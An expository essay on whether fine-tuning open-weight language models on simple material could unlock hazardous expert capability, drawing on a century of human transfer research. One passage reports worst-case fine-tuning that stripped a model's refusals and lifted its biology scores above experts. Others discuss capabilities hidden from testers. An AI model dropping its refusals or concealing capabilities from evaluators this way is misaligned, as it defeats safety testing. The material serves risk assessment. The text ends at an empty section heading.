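# How far training on simple examples carries over to dangerous expert tasks

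## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are computer programs that learn from text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download and train further, often on ordinary teaching material such as textbook exercises or old exam questions. Safety researchers want to know how far such training could carry over to tasks in biology, chemistry or computer security where an expert's skill could do great harm if misused. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for more than a century. They use the term transfer for the effect of learning one task on performance in another.

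Suppose a developer tests a model before publishing it, finds that it scores below human specialists on hazardous tasks, and is somewhat reassured. Some months later, a stranger trains the model further on school-level science. Could that training raise the model to expert level on the hazardous tasks? If so, the pre-release scores were a poor guide to the capabilities the developer made available.

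Developers now face this decision often. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that customers could at first use only through the company's own service. The company planned to publish it the following week, after outside safety testing. By December 1, Amazon (2026) was listing Inkling 2 Small among the published models it compared with its own new release, Ergo. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company trained an earlier model, Inkling, further to find out the worst it could do, before judging whether release would add to the risk from models already public.

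### Open weights

A language model contains a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. Inkling has 975 billion of them, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. People often call such models "open source", but developers usually withhold the training data and code. People can run or retrain the model without them.

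A company can publish a closed model at any time, but it cannot take the model back afterwards. Websites that host models can remove the files, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a real barrier to casual misuse. Copies on private machines remain, however, and the developer cannot force a fix onto them. Some companies also let customers retrain a closed model, but the retraining runs on the company's own servers, where the company can watch and intervene.

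Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill, so they expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But one such actor may be enough, because a retrained copy can circulate as freely as the original.

### How a model gets its abilities

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most computing power. The developer gives the model a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the model repeatedly predicts what comes next. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers filter the text, but they do not choose each skill the model learns from it. The text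 includes a good deal of expert writing unless someone has removed it, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much of that expertise the model can use.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a far smaller set of chosen examples. Each pairs an input with the answer the trainer wants, and those answers are the supervision. For a question x with correct answer y, the model assigns that answer some probability p(y | x), and training reduces the loss, −log p(y | x). With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit when the model gives the correct answer a probability of one half, three bits at one eighth, and zero at certainty. The set can be very small. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 160 questions.

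In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the result. Only attempts the model makes can earn a reward, so the process cannot reinforce a skill that never appears by chance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, citing evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new knowledge or reasoning ability and only concentrates the model's output on correct answers it could already have produced. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a long run of small rewarded steps may lead to answers the original model would practically never have produced, and making such answers likely is close to making them possible.

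### What fine-tuning can change

A model's test score can rise after fine-tuning just because the model has stopped refusing. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI was about to publish. The release version scored 0.0 on one biology test with written answers, purely because it refused. After further training, the model scored higher than human experts on the same test. They attribute the improvement across their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. They also produced a version that almost never refused and was about as good at general science questions as before, so users could get more help from it even though it was no more capable.

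Fine-tuning can also bring out latent ability, which the model has from pretraining but does not show under ordinary prompting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) provides some useful terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but may not include a French dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a tester who has not found the prompt that works. Latent ability is slightly broader because it also includes abilities that no known prompt will bring out but a little training will. Very little training can be enough. In *Quantifying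 Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters, which could hardly store a new subject, recovered up to half of a performance gap.

Teaching, by contrast, gives the model knowledge or skill it lacked. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides a harmless example. It followed a model as it learned the catalogue numbers of medical terms, which can't be worked out by reasoning. Where the model already had some trace of the right pairing, it finished learning by the tenth pass through the material. For the remaining terms, learning continued through the twentieth. Bringing out and teaching therefore happened in the same training run, which is probably usual.

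Willingness to answer matters a great deal for safety, but only latent ability and newly taught knowledge or skill affect whether a model could become an expert. These two can be hard to tell apart before training, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it may start from identical scores, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Someone with few resources may need only a little data and computing power to bring out a latent ability, but if the ability is absent, they have to supply the missing information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

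The difference between bringing out what a model already knows and teaching it something new is clearer with school-level material. A school textbook cannot teach specialist knowledge it does not contain, so if a model became an expert after training on one, nearly all of the expertise must have been there since pretraining. However, easy exercises might instil a general habit, such as working in steps or checking a result, that helps the model use what it has. It is not obvious whether to call that bringing out or teaching, and the distinction may not be clean enough to decide.

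### Two meanings of "simple"

Training material can be simple because it is less difficult than the target task within the same subject. It can also seem simple because it has little to do with the target task. The word "simple" covers both difficulty and relevance, which vary independently.

Training examples can differ from the target task in difficulty and in subject. If the target is a university astronomy exam, a school question about why the Moon has phases is easy and close in subject, while a research student's problem about a star's spectrum is close but hard. A list of common words to spell is easy but far from astronomy, and a postgraduate paper on contract law is both far from it and hard. Training on Moon questions relies on ability carrying over from easy to hard problems within a subject. With the spelling list, ability would have to carry over from one subject to another,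 which seems less likely.

Research on language models has mostly studied easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model fine-tuned only on easy problems performs on hard ones. Psychologists have argued more about transfer between different tasks. They call it near transfer when the practised task closely resembles the new one and far transfer when the two share little. There is no agreed way to measure how closely two tasks resemble each other. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that practice carries over only to the extent that two tasks have components in common. This is a starting point for such a measure, provided one can identify the components.

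Difficulty has no single measure either. Hase and colleagues used seven, including school grade, an expert's rating, question length and the number of reasoning steps in the solution. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures agreed only weakly with each other. For example, a long question may need only one reasoning step, and a third-grade question may need four.

Real training sets tend to differ from the test in both difficulty and subject. In one experiment, Hase and colleagues trained on third-grade science questions and tested on college questions that included mathematics and computer science. The test was harder than the training material, and part of it also covered different subjects. If performance suffers in such a case, difficulty is only one possible reason. The stranger with the school science books would be in the same position, since hazardous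 expert work often involves practical judgement that no school course teaches.

### The share of the gap that easy training recovers

To say how well easy material substitutes for hard material, researchers need a number. The usual one compares three scores, all on the same hard test:

gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

Hase and colleagues call this measure the Supervision Gap Recovered. They count a model as trained even when the examples are only placed in its prompt and its weights do not change. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 40 before any training, 55 after training on easy questions and 60 after training on hard ones. Easy training adds 15 of the 20 points that hard training adds, so the gap recovered is 15/20, or 75%. The value is 100% when easy questions work as well as hard ones, 0% when they do not help, and negative when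 they lower the score.

Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%. These are shares of the improvement that hard training achieves, which can be very small, so a high value does not necessarily mean that a model is close to expertise. If the three scores are 40, 43 and 44, the ratio is again 75%, but the gain is only three points. The ratio is also fragile in this case, since one more point on the middle score would raise it to 100%.

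The formula does not include human experts' scores. If specialists score 85 on the test, the model in the first example is still 30 points below them after easy training, and would have been 25 points below after hard training. Measured against the experts, easy training has closed 15 points of a 45-point gap, or a third. Training could also take a model past the upper reference point. Hase and colleagues trained models on as few as ten hard questions, and a determined person could use many thousands.

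Refusals can also distort the ratio. Suppose a model scores 0 because it refuses every question, but would score 50 if it answered them. Easy training raises its score to 52 and hard training to 54. The formula gives 52/54, or about 96%, but 50 points of each gain come from the model no longer refusing. Starting from 50 instead gives 2/4, or 50%. For hazardous subjects, the untrained score therefore has to come from a version of the model that answers the questions.

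The expert score must also come from the right test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests, the best models, including open-weight ones, came within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on a test of tacit biological knowledge, which practitioners have but seldom write down. Wallace and colleagues, reporting on the same round of testing, found that models fell far short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and that gpt-oss remained below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness.

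## Experiments on how practice carries over in people

### Formal discipline

Educators long defended teaching Latin and mathematics by arguing that these subjects strengthen the mind in general. On this view, known as formal discipline, memory, attention and reasoning are like muscles, so a pupil who exercises them on Latin grammar should also use them better in business or science. *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) traces the idea back to Plato's *Republic*. If it were right, simple training could improve performance at almost any expert task, however little the two had in common.

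In 1903 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published a selection of claims, from about fifty books on psychology and teaching, that training in one subject carries over to other activities. One author wrote that the habits of mind a pupil forms through mathematics soon extend to "the ordinary pursuits of life". There seemed to be plenty of evidence for this in schools, since pupils who took the traditional subjects often reasoned well.

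Thorndike came to think that subjects such as Latin and mathematics seemed to produce good thinkers because good thinkers chose them. In the 1920s he measured how much thousands of pupils improved over a year on a test of general intelligence, and compared them by the subjects they took. Averaging two rounds, he credited algebra, geometry and trigonometry with 2.99 points, physical training with 0.83, and Latin or French with 0.79. Pupils' ability at the start of the year mattered far more than which subjects they took. The mathematics result gave some support to the doctrine that certain subjects train general thinking, but Latin or French did no better than physical training.

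### Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments

Comparisons between pupils cannot easily separate the effect of studying a subject from the abilities of those who choose it. Thorndike and Woodworth had already tried a more direct method in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They tested people on one task, trained them on a different task until they had clearly improved, then repeated the original test. Any change in the scores would be due to the training, provided nothing else affected them. They chose closely related tasks because they thought it was already clear that, for example, practice at spotting words does not improve mental arithmetic.

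In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes in square centimetres, with three squares of known size for comparison. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they retook the original test, which included rectangles of the practised shape as well as triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size.

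By the end of training, the six people's average errors ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 square centimetres on the practised rectangles and from 5.2 to 21.0 on the triangles, circles and irregular figures. Four of the six had improved on these figures since the first test, one from an average error of 15.8 to 11.1, but the other two had become worse. Relative to their first scores, five of the six did better on rectangles of the familiar shape than on the other figures.

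The exception was a subject identified as Be., whose average error on the other figures fell from 28.0 to 5.2. Thorndike and Woodworth attribute the improvement to Be. having noticed a tendency to err in one direction and begun to allow for it, which helps with a circle as much as with a rectangle.

Even among the rectangles, skill spread unevenly. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump like this could be luck, but such jumps were too common in most of the data for chance to explain.

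Thorndike and Woodworth also had five people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this training, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A among other capitals. Their speed on these tests tended to improve more than their accuracy, and neither improved as much as it did on the practised task. Accuracy rose most for words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, pairs that each share a letter with *e* and *s*.

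Training individual subjects for longer gave similar results. After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, one subject, W., needed 30% less time for verbs and made half as many errors. On other parts of speech, W. needed only 4% less time and made 50 errors instead of 15. Small savings like this may not come from the training at all, since eight people who took three of the tests twice, with no training in between, needed 5% to 14% less time on the second attempt, though they also missed more words.

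Thorndike and Woodworth called these experiments rough. The pages they used before and after training differed in difficulty, and they had few subjects. In 1911 the psychologist W. G. Sleight published a more careful experiment on memory with 84 girls aged about twelve and a half. Three groups spent 720 minutes over six weeks memorising poetry, numerical tables or the substance of prose passages, while a fourth group had no practice. On a set of ten memory tests, the trained groups finished an average of 5 to 10 points ahead of the untrained group, compared with a gain of 52 points from taking the tests repeatedly.

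Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from their experiments that practice carries over only through shared components, or "identical elements". They thought that words such as "attention" and "observation" each cover many separate abilities, each tied to particular material. Thorndike later gave the example that practice at adding helps only with the parts of multiplying that involve adding. If they are right, someone who has trained on simple exercises still has to learn every step that only the expert task contains.

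### Judd's underwater target

Charles Judd, another American psychologist, thought people can carry over a principle they have understood. In an experiment he described in 1908, boys in the fifth and sixth grades threw small darts at a target under water. Light bends as it passes from water into air, so the target was not where it appeared to be. Judd explained this to one group and left another to learn by practice alone.

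Both groups did about equally well with the target under twelve inches of water. When Judd reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who had only practised kept missing by a wide margin, while those who knew about refraction adjusted quickly. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* presents this as an early challenge to the theory of identical elements. A boy can learn by trial and error how far from the target's apparent position to aim, but that correction is too large in shallower water, and a boy who understands refraction has reason to expect this.

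Judd did not report how many boys took part or what they scored. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried something similar with ninety eighth-grade boys. They used an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. A third of the boys received no explanation, a third read a short account of refraction, and a third read the same account with one added sentence on how deeper water shifts the image further. The researchers counted a depth as mastered once a boy scored three good hits in a row.

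| What the boys read | Average shots to mastery, six inches of water | Average shots to mastery, two inches of water |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Account of refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Account of refraction and the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

The target appeared about 3.1 inches from its real position under six inches of water, and about 1.0 inch from it under two inches. A good hit had to land within 0.7 inches of the centre, so a boy who kept his old correction when the depth changed would miss.

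The explanation helped at both depths, and the extra sentence roughly doubled the benefit, but most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The most reliable difference is at two inches, between boys who had read nothing and boys who had read the fuller explanation. Hendrickson and Schroeder calculated a 99% chance that this difference was real.

These results support Judd only in part. All three groups needed about three fewer shots at the second depth than at the first, so even boys who had read nothing seem to have benefited from the earlier practice. The boys with the fuller account were about 1.4 shots ahead at both depths. Knowing the principle seems to have helped them at each depth separately, with little sign that it made practice at one depth more useful at the other.

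### Knowing something and failing to think of it

Judd's boys heard the explanation just before a task it obviously applied to. Outside a laboratory, people usually have to work out for themselves what they know that is relevant. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied how often people succeed.

One experiment used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a ray that can destroy a patient's stomach tumour. At full strength the ray also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through, and at low strength it affects neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Before seeing the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he divides his army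 into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time.

The story and the puzzle have the same solution but share hardly any subject matter. In some conditions, the instructions included a hint that an earlier story might help, but did not explain how. Students who had read three stories were not told which one was relevant.

| What the students had | Number of students | Share who found the solution, at least in part |
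|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story in front of them, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
| The fortress story and two unrelated stories, memorised, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The fortress story and two unrelated stories, memorised, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The fortress story alone, memorised, no hint | 17 | 41% |

The last three groups are small, so the difference between 20% and 41% could well be chance, but the effect of the hint is much too large to be chance. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students did significantly better with a hint.

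To apply something they have learned to a new problem, people have to remember it, notice that it is relevant, and work out which parts correspond. The students in the three-story experiment remembered the fortress story well. Those given the hint recalled an average of 32.1 of its 43 statements, and those not given it recalled 33.5. Matching the soldiers to the rays was not especially hard either, since eleven of the twelve students with the hint succeeded. The students without the hint mostly failed to notice the connection. Twelve of the fifteen said it had not occurred to them to use the stories, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of the fifteen actually used them.

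They describe the students' knowledge as "encapsulated" in the memory exercise. A test without the hint would have suggested that most of the students had learned nothing useful. The hint supplied no part of the solution, much like the reasonable prompts that Greenblatt and colleagues allow when they test what a language model can do. But it would not have helped someone who had not read the story.

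How closely the story matched the puzzle also mattered. In another version, the general sends his soldiers down several roads to put on a parade, and there is no enemy to defeat. With this story and a hint, 49% of students solved the puzzle, compared with 76% for the attack on the fortress. Students could also apply solutions they had thought of themselves. When Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its solution, 22 thought of dividing the army, and 41% of those went on to solve the tumour puzzle, compared with 13% of the others. Some of that difference may come from general skill at puzzles.

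In further experiments, published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to get people to notice the connection unaided. Asking students to summarise a single story, stating its principle for them or adding a diagram made little difference. Giving them two different stories with the same solution worked better. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that several examples can lead a person to form a general rule, or schema, which is easier to apply to a new problem than the examples themselves. Students who better described what the stories had in common solved the puzzle more often. But other psychologists found that the benefit could disappear when students met the puzzle in a different setting a few minutes after reading the stories.

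A stated principle helped Judd's boys more than it helped these participants, probably because the boys had just heard an explanation about the very target in front of them and did not need to search their memories. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review chapter on training for work, makes a related point about ordinary teaching. If an exercise always makes it obvious which procedure to use, the learner gets no practice at recognising when to use it. For example, someone who has done all the exercises at the end of a chapter on percentages may still not think of percentages when comparing two loans.

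People sometimes carry a solution over without noticing. Taatgen describes a 2011 experiment by Samuel Day and Robert Goldstone in which people learned to control a ball that swung between two elastic bands and then had to stabilise the population of a city. Both tasks followed the same underlying principle, and practice with the ball helped with the city. Day and Goldstone think people reused parts of their mental picture of the ball without explicitly comparing the two tasks. In the tumour puzzle, however, failure to notice the similarity clearly prevented most transfer.

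### Counting the shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth never said exactly what an element was. In the 1980s Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed that it was a production rule, which pairs a condition with an action. A typist's rules might include "if the next correction is on another line, move to that line". A skill consists of many such rules. Researchers can write them out, run them on a computer to check that they perform the task, and count how many two tasks share.

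Singley and Anderson tested the idea on students at a secretarial school who could type but had never used a text editor. The students spent three hours a day for six days correcting pages, each marked with six changes. Two of the three editors, ED and EDT, showed one line at a time and needed a typed command for every change. The third, Emacs, showed a page of text and let the user move a cursor through it. Some students used Emacs throughout. Others spent four days on one or both of the line editors and then switched to Emacs. In their 1989 book, Singley and Anderson described the three editors with 107 rules, some of which applied to more than one editor.

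They measured transfer by how much time earlier practice on a different editor saved:

transfer = (first-day time − time after switching) / (first-day time − time without switching)

All three times are for the same editor, but they come from different groups of people. For example, students who started with ED needed 115 seconds per change on their first day. Those who switched to ED on the third day, after two days with EDT, needed 46 seconds, and those who had used ED without switching needed 44. Practice on EDT therefore saved 69 seconds and practice on ED saved 71, which gives 69/71, or 97%.

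This measure has the same form as the gap recovered in experiments on language models, with practice on a different editor in place of training on easy questions. It is just as unreliable when direct practice saves little time.

Singley and Anderson predicted the figure by counting the rules that two editors shared, giving more weight to rules that people used often. Here is an invented example, much simpler than the real editors. Someone who knows one editor switches to another, where deleting a line takes the following six rules.

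| Rule for the new editor | Uses per deletion | Known from the old editor |
|---|---|---|
| If a change remains, then read it | 1 | Yes |
| If the right line is further down, then decide to move down | 3 | Yes |
| If moving down, then press the new editor's key for that | 3 | No |
| If the change is a deletion, then decide to delete | 1 | Yes |
| If deleting, then press the new editor's key for that | 1 | No |
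| If the deletion is done, then check it | 1 | Yes |

Four of the six rules are familiar, but they account for six of the ten uses, so the predicted transfer is 60%. If beginners need 100 seconds per deletion and people who have practised on this editor need 50, direct practice saves 50 seconds. Practice on the old editor should save 60% of that, or 30 seconds, so someone who switches editors should start at about 70 seconds per deletion.

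Taatgen compares the real predictions with the results. The figures cover only the time students spent planning, since most of their improvement was in planning time.

| Practised editor and new editor | Stage of the task | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED, then EDT | Finding the line | 87% | 68% |
| EDT, then ED | Finding the line | 91% | 75% |
| ED or EDT, then Emacs | Finding the line | 61% | 39% |
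| ED, then EDT | Changing the line | 105% | 90% |
| EDT, then ED | Changing the line | 99% | 85% |
| ED or EDT, then Emacs | Changing the line | 62% | 27% |

The rule counts correctly predict that practice carries over better between the two line editors than from either of them to Emacs. But they underestimate transfer in every row, by 14 to 35 percentage points. The shortfall is greatest for Emacs, where observed transfer was about twice the predicted amount. People evidently carried over something that Singley and Anderson's rules did not include.

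These figures are far higher than the modest effects that Thorndike, Woodworth and Sleight found, although Singley and Anderson were defending a version of the same theory. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. With any text editor, a person correcting a page has to read the marked change, find the place and decide what to do, and these steps take up most of a beginner's time. A simple exercise can be excellent preparation for a harder task if it includes the steps that make the harder task slow.

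### Can the theory explain any result?

The main objection to the theory of identical elements is that it may be circular. As the National Academies chapter explains, a psychologist who first observes transfer and then infers that the tasks must have shared elements has explained nothing. If there is no transfer, the same psychologist can conclude that the elements were not identical, so no result could count against the theory.

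Some of the early explanations are open to this criticism. Thorndike and Woodworth identified Be.'s habit of correcting guesses as a shared element only after Be. had done unusually well. The theory could also explain Judd's result, because by 1903 Thorndike already counted general principles and ideas about method as possible elements. On that account, the boys who understood refraction had one more element to carry from deep water to shallow. That may be true, but the theory did not predict which principles would carry over.

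Shared elements are also hard to recognise just by looking at two tasks. The National Academies chapter gives two examples. In an experiment by Donald MacKay, people who spoke English and German said a sentence twelve times, speaking as fast as they could. When they then said it in the other language, they were just as fast, although their mouths were making entirely different movements. In an experiment by Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp, people practised problems such as whether A + 2 = D, where the number says how many letters to count forward. At first, each extra step in the count added about 486 milliseconds to the time they took to answer. After twelve sessions of nearly 500 problems each, it added only 45. With a new set of letters, the delay returned almost to its original level, even though the task was otherwise the same.

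Both results can be explained by choosing the right elements. MacKay's speakers could already pronounce both languages fluently, so they only had to practise the content of the sentence, which was the same in both. Logan and Klapp's subjects had probably memorised the answers to particular problems and were no longer counting. But sentence content and memorised answers are very different kinds of element, and someone who can choose between them after seeing the data can explain almost any result.

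Researchers can answer the objection by writing down the production rules before they look at the results. Kieras and Bovair (1986), in *The acquisition of procedures from text*, taught people procedures through step-by-step instructions. The number of new rules in a procedure predicted how much extra time people would need to learn it. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) describes an even more direct test, which used an existing rule model of text editing to predict training time for two screen editors. The editors differed only in whether the user gave the command or its object first. The experiment confirmed the predictions.

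Rules also make the theory testable. In programming, predicting what a piece of code will produce requires different rules from writing code to produce a given result, because the condition and the action change places. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) explain in *The Role of Examples and Rules* that practice in one direction should therefore not help in the other. In a 1988 experiment, people were much better in the direction they had practised. A later experiment confirmed this but also found some transfer in the reverse direction, which a strict version of the theory does not allow.

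Taatgen addresses such shortfalls by breaking the rules into smaller pieces, each of which only moves or compares a single item of information, whatever the item is. In the seemingly unrelated tasks of counting from two to five and deciding whether a canary is an animal, a person retrieves the next item from memory, checks whether it is the one they want, and if not continues from there. A computer model that has learned to count in this way learns the animal task faster. For the change from line editors to Emacs, the model gives 66% transfer for finding the line and 57% for changing it, close to the observed 61% and 62%.

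Taatgen had the results of the editor experiment long before building the model, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Smaller elements make it easier to find overlap between any two tasks, which could revive the original objection. Taatgen limits this freedom by using the same set of basic operations for every task and by simulating the learning itself, so an overlap counts only if it saves the model time in the simulation. The model also implies that transfer declines with long practice, as rules for one editor replace general habits. Some earlier experiments had found such a decline. Taatgen extends the approach to training that seems to improve quite different tasks, though experiments on such far transfer have produced conflicting results.

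A researcher can write out the rules for using a text editor in advance because there are few commands and the steps are easy to observe. Expert laboratory work is much harder to describe this way, partly because it relies on tacit knowledge. Without a list of the rules for that work, researchers can use the theory of identical elements to suggest that a school exercise will contribute little to it, but they cannot estimate how much.

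## Reviews and meta-analyses of far transfer in people

Psychologists can estimate how far practice carries over by averaging the results of many training experiments, without listing the elements that two tasks share. Hundreds of these experiments, mostly from the past twenty-five years, have tested whether chess, music lessons, video games or memory exercises make people better at other things. The researchers hoped to strengthen general abilities such as reasoning and attention, so the experiments are in effect a modern test of formal discipline.

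### How researchers pool experiments

Few of these experiments are large enough to settle much alone. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) found a median of about 20 people per group. An experiment that small has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the improvement is at least 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. On a typical IQ test it is 15 points, so the training would have to add 12 to 14 points. An experiment would need about 175 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a more plausible gain of 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 points.

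A meta-analysis combines the small experiments. Researchers first put every result on a common scale:

effect size = (average of trained group − average of control group) / standard deviation

They then average the effect sizes, giving each a weight of 1/v, where v is the variance that chance alone would produce in that result. Suppose the effect size is 0.50 in an experiment with 40 people and 0.10 in one with 400. If each experiment has two equal groups, v is roughly 4 divided by the number of people, so the weights are 10 and 100. The weighted average is (10 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.10) / 110, or about 0.14, compared with a simple average of 0.30.

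Researchers also estimate how much the true effect varies between experiments, after allowing for chance. If that variation is close to zero, there is nothing to gain from asking why some experiments succeeded and others failed. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, think their field has wasted a lot of effort on that question. They borrow a warning from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer simulated thirty studies of the correlation between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. Each study had about 40 people, and the true correlation was always 0.33, but chance alone produced results from −0.10 to 0.56. The computer also labelled the organisations large or small at random, yet the correlation was significant in 83% of the studies in large organisations and only 50% of those in small ones.

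Averaging reduces chance errors, but it can't remove an error that most of the experiments share, such as publication bias. If researchers and journals tend to leave failed experiments unpublished, the average of the published ones will be too high. The bias is greatest among small experiments, since they reach statistical significance only when the measured effect is large. Researchers can check whether smaller experiments report larger effects and estimate what the average would be without the bias, though the estimate depends on assumptions about which results are missing.

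The choice of control group can cause another shared error. A passive control group carries on as usual while the other group trains. The trained group may do better on the final test because they expect to, or because the training was new and exciting. An active control group spends the same amount of time on another activity. Gobet and Sala want that activity to be mentally demanding and to seem as likely to work, so that it differs from the training only in the component under test. For example, a study could compare people practising memory exercises with people practising a visual search task that gets harder as they improve.

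### Chess, music and memory exercises

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. The gap could arise because chess makes people cleverer or because clever people choose it, as Thorndike suspected of Latin. To find out, Sala and Gobet pooled experiments that taught children and young adolescents chess or music, or trained their working memory, which holds information in mind during a task such as mental arithmetic. The experiments measured performance in school subjects and on general cognitive tests.

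| Training | Average effect, all experiments | Against passive control groups | Against active control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Nearly all experiments | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Most of the average benefit in the first column disappears when the control group is also given an activity. With these active control groups, the 95% confidence intervals run from −0.07 to 0.12 for music and from −0.05 to 0.15 for working memory, so the true average benefit could be zero and is unlikely to be more than about two IQ points. Chess has the largest effect in the first column, but its experiments are the weakest.

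Working-memory exercises did improve scores on other memory tests, by 0.44 standard deviations against active control groups and 0.46 against passive ones. This near transfer is solid, but it raises a difficulty for Sala and Gobet's explanation of the far-transfer results. They think expectation and excitement probably produced the apparent gains in reasoning and school subjects. The same expectations would be expected to inflate the memory gain against passive groups, yet it was almost the same against both. Perhaps experiments with active control groups are also more careful in other ways, in which case their lower far-transfer figures are still more credible.

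### Combining the meta-analyses

Each meta-analysis covers one kind of training or one kind of person, and its average still contains some chance error. A second-order meta-analysis uses these averages as its data. Researchers calculate a grand mean, then compare how much the averages vary with how much they would vary from chance error alone. If chance error accounts for all the variation, they replace each average with the grand mean, because they infer that the effect doesn't really differ between kinds of training or people.

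According to Gobet and Sala, who both took part, the analysis by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues covered 14 meta-analyses with 332 samples, 1,555 effect sizes and 21,968 participants. Four of the meta-analyses, with 99 samples, concern near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tests. The other ten, with 233 samples, concern far transfer from working-memory training, video games, music, chess and "exergames", which combine mental and physical exercise.

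| Far transfer in the ten meta-analyses | All control groups, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Lowest and highest average | 0.04 and 0.19 | −0.03 and 0.02 |
| Variance expected from chance | 0.00235 | 0.00302 |
| Variance observed | 0.00129 | 0.00014 |

In both columns, the averages vary less than expected by chance, so the estimated true variation is zero. Near transfer, by contrast, remained after the corrections, and its size depended on who received the training. Sala and colleagues conclude that trained skills fail to generalise, regardless of the programme or who takes it, and call this an "invariant of human cognition".

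Given the expected variance, the ten corrected averages in the second column should have spread more than four times as widely as they did. The correction methods may have drawn them together, so 0.00 is probably less exact than it looks. Some of the averages also come from few samples, such as three for chess and four for video games in older adults. Still, even the uncorrected figure of 0.12 is equivalent to less than two IQ points.

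Many researchers dispute this reading. Au and colleagues compared active with passive control groups across earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues counted some experiments more than once, used nothing published after 2016, and mixed near with far transfer, which would hide a difference that appears only in far transfer. They also complain that researchers count too many control groups as active. A laboratory in Padua has reported that memory training in older adults produces unusually large near and far transfer, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual search task, they found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer.

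Another objection is that training may help some people a lot even if its average effect is zero. People who improve most on the exercises often also improve most on the other tests. Gobet and Sala answer that this correlation can arise without any effect of training. They add that if the true average is zero and some people benefit, training must make others worse, which nobody has a reason to expect.

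### Reviews since 2024

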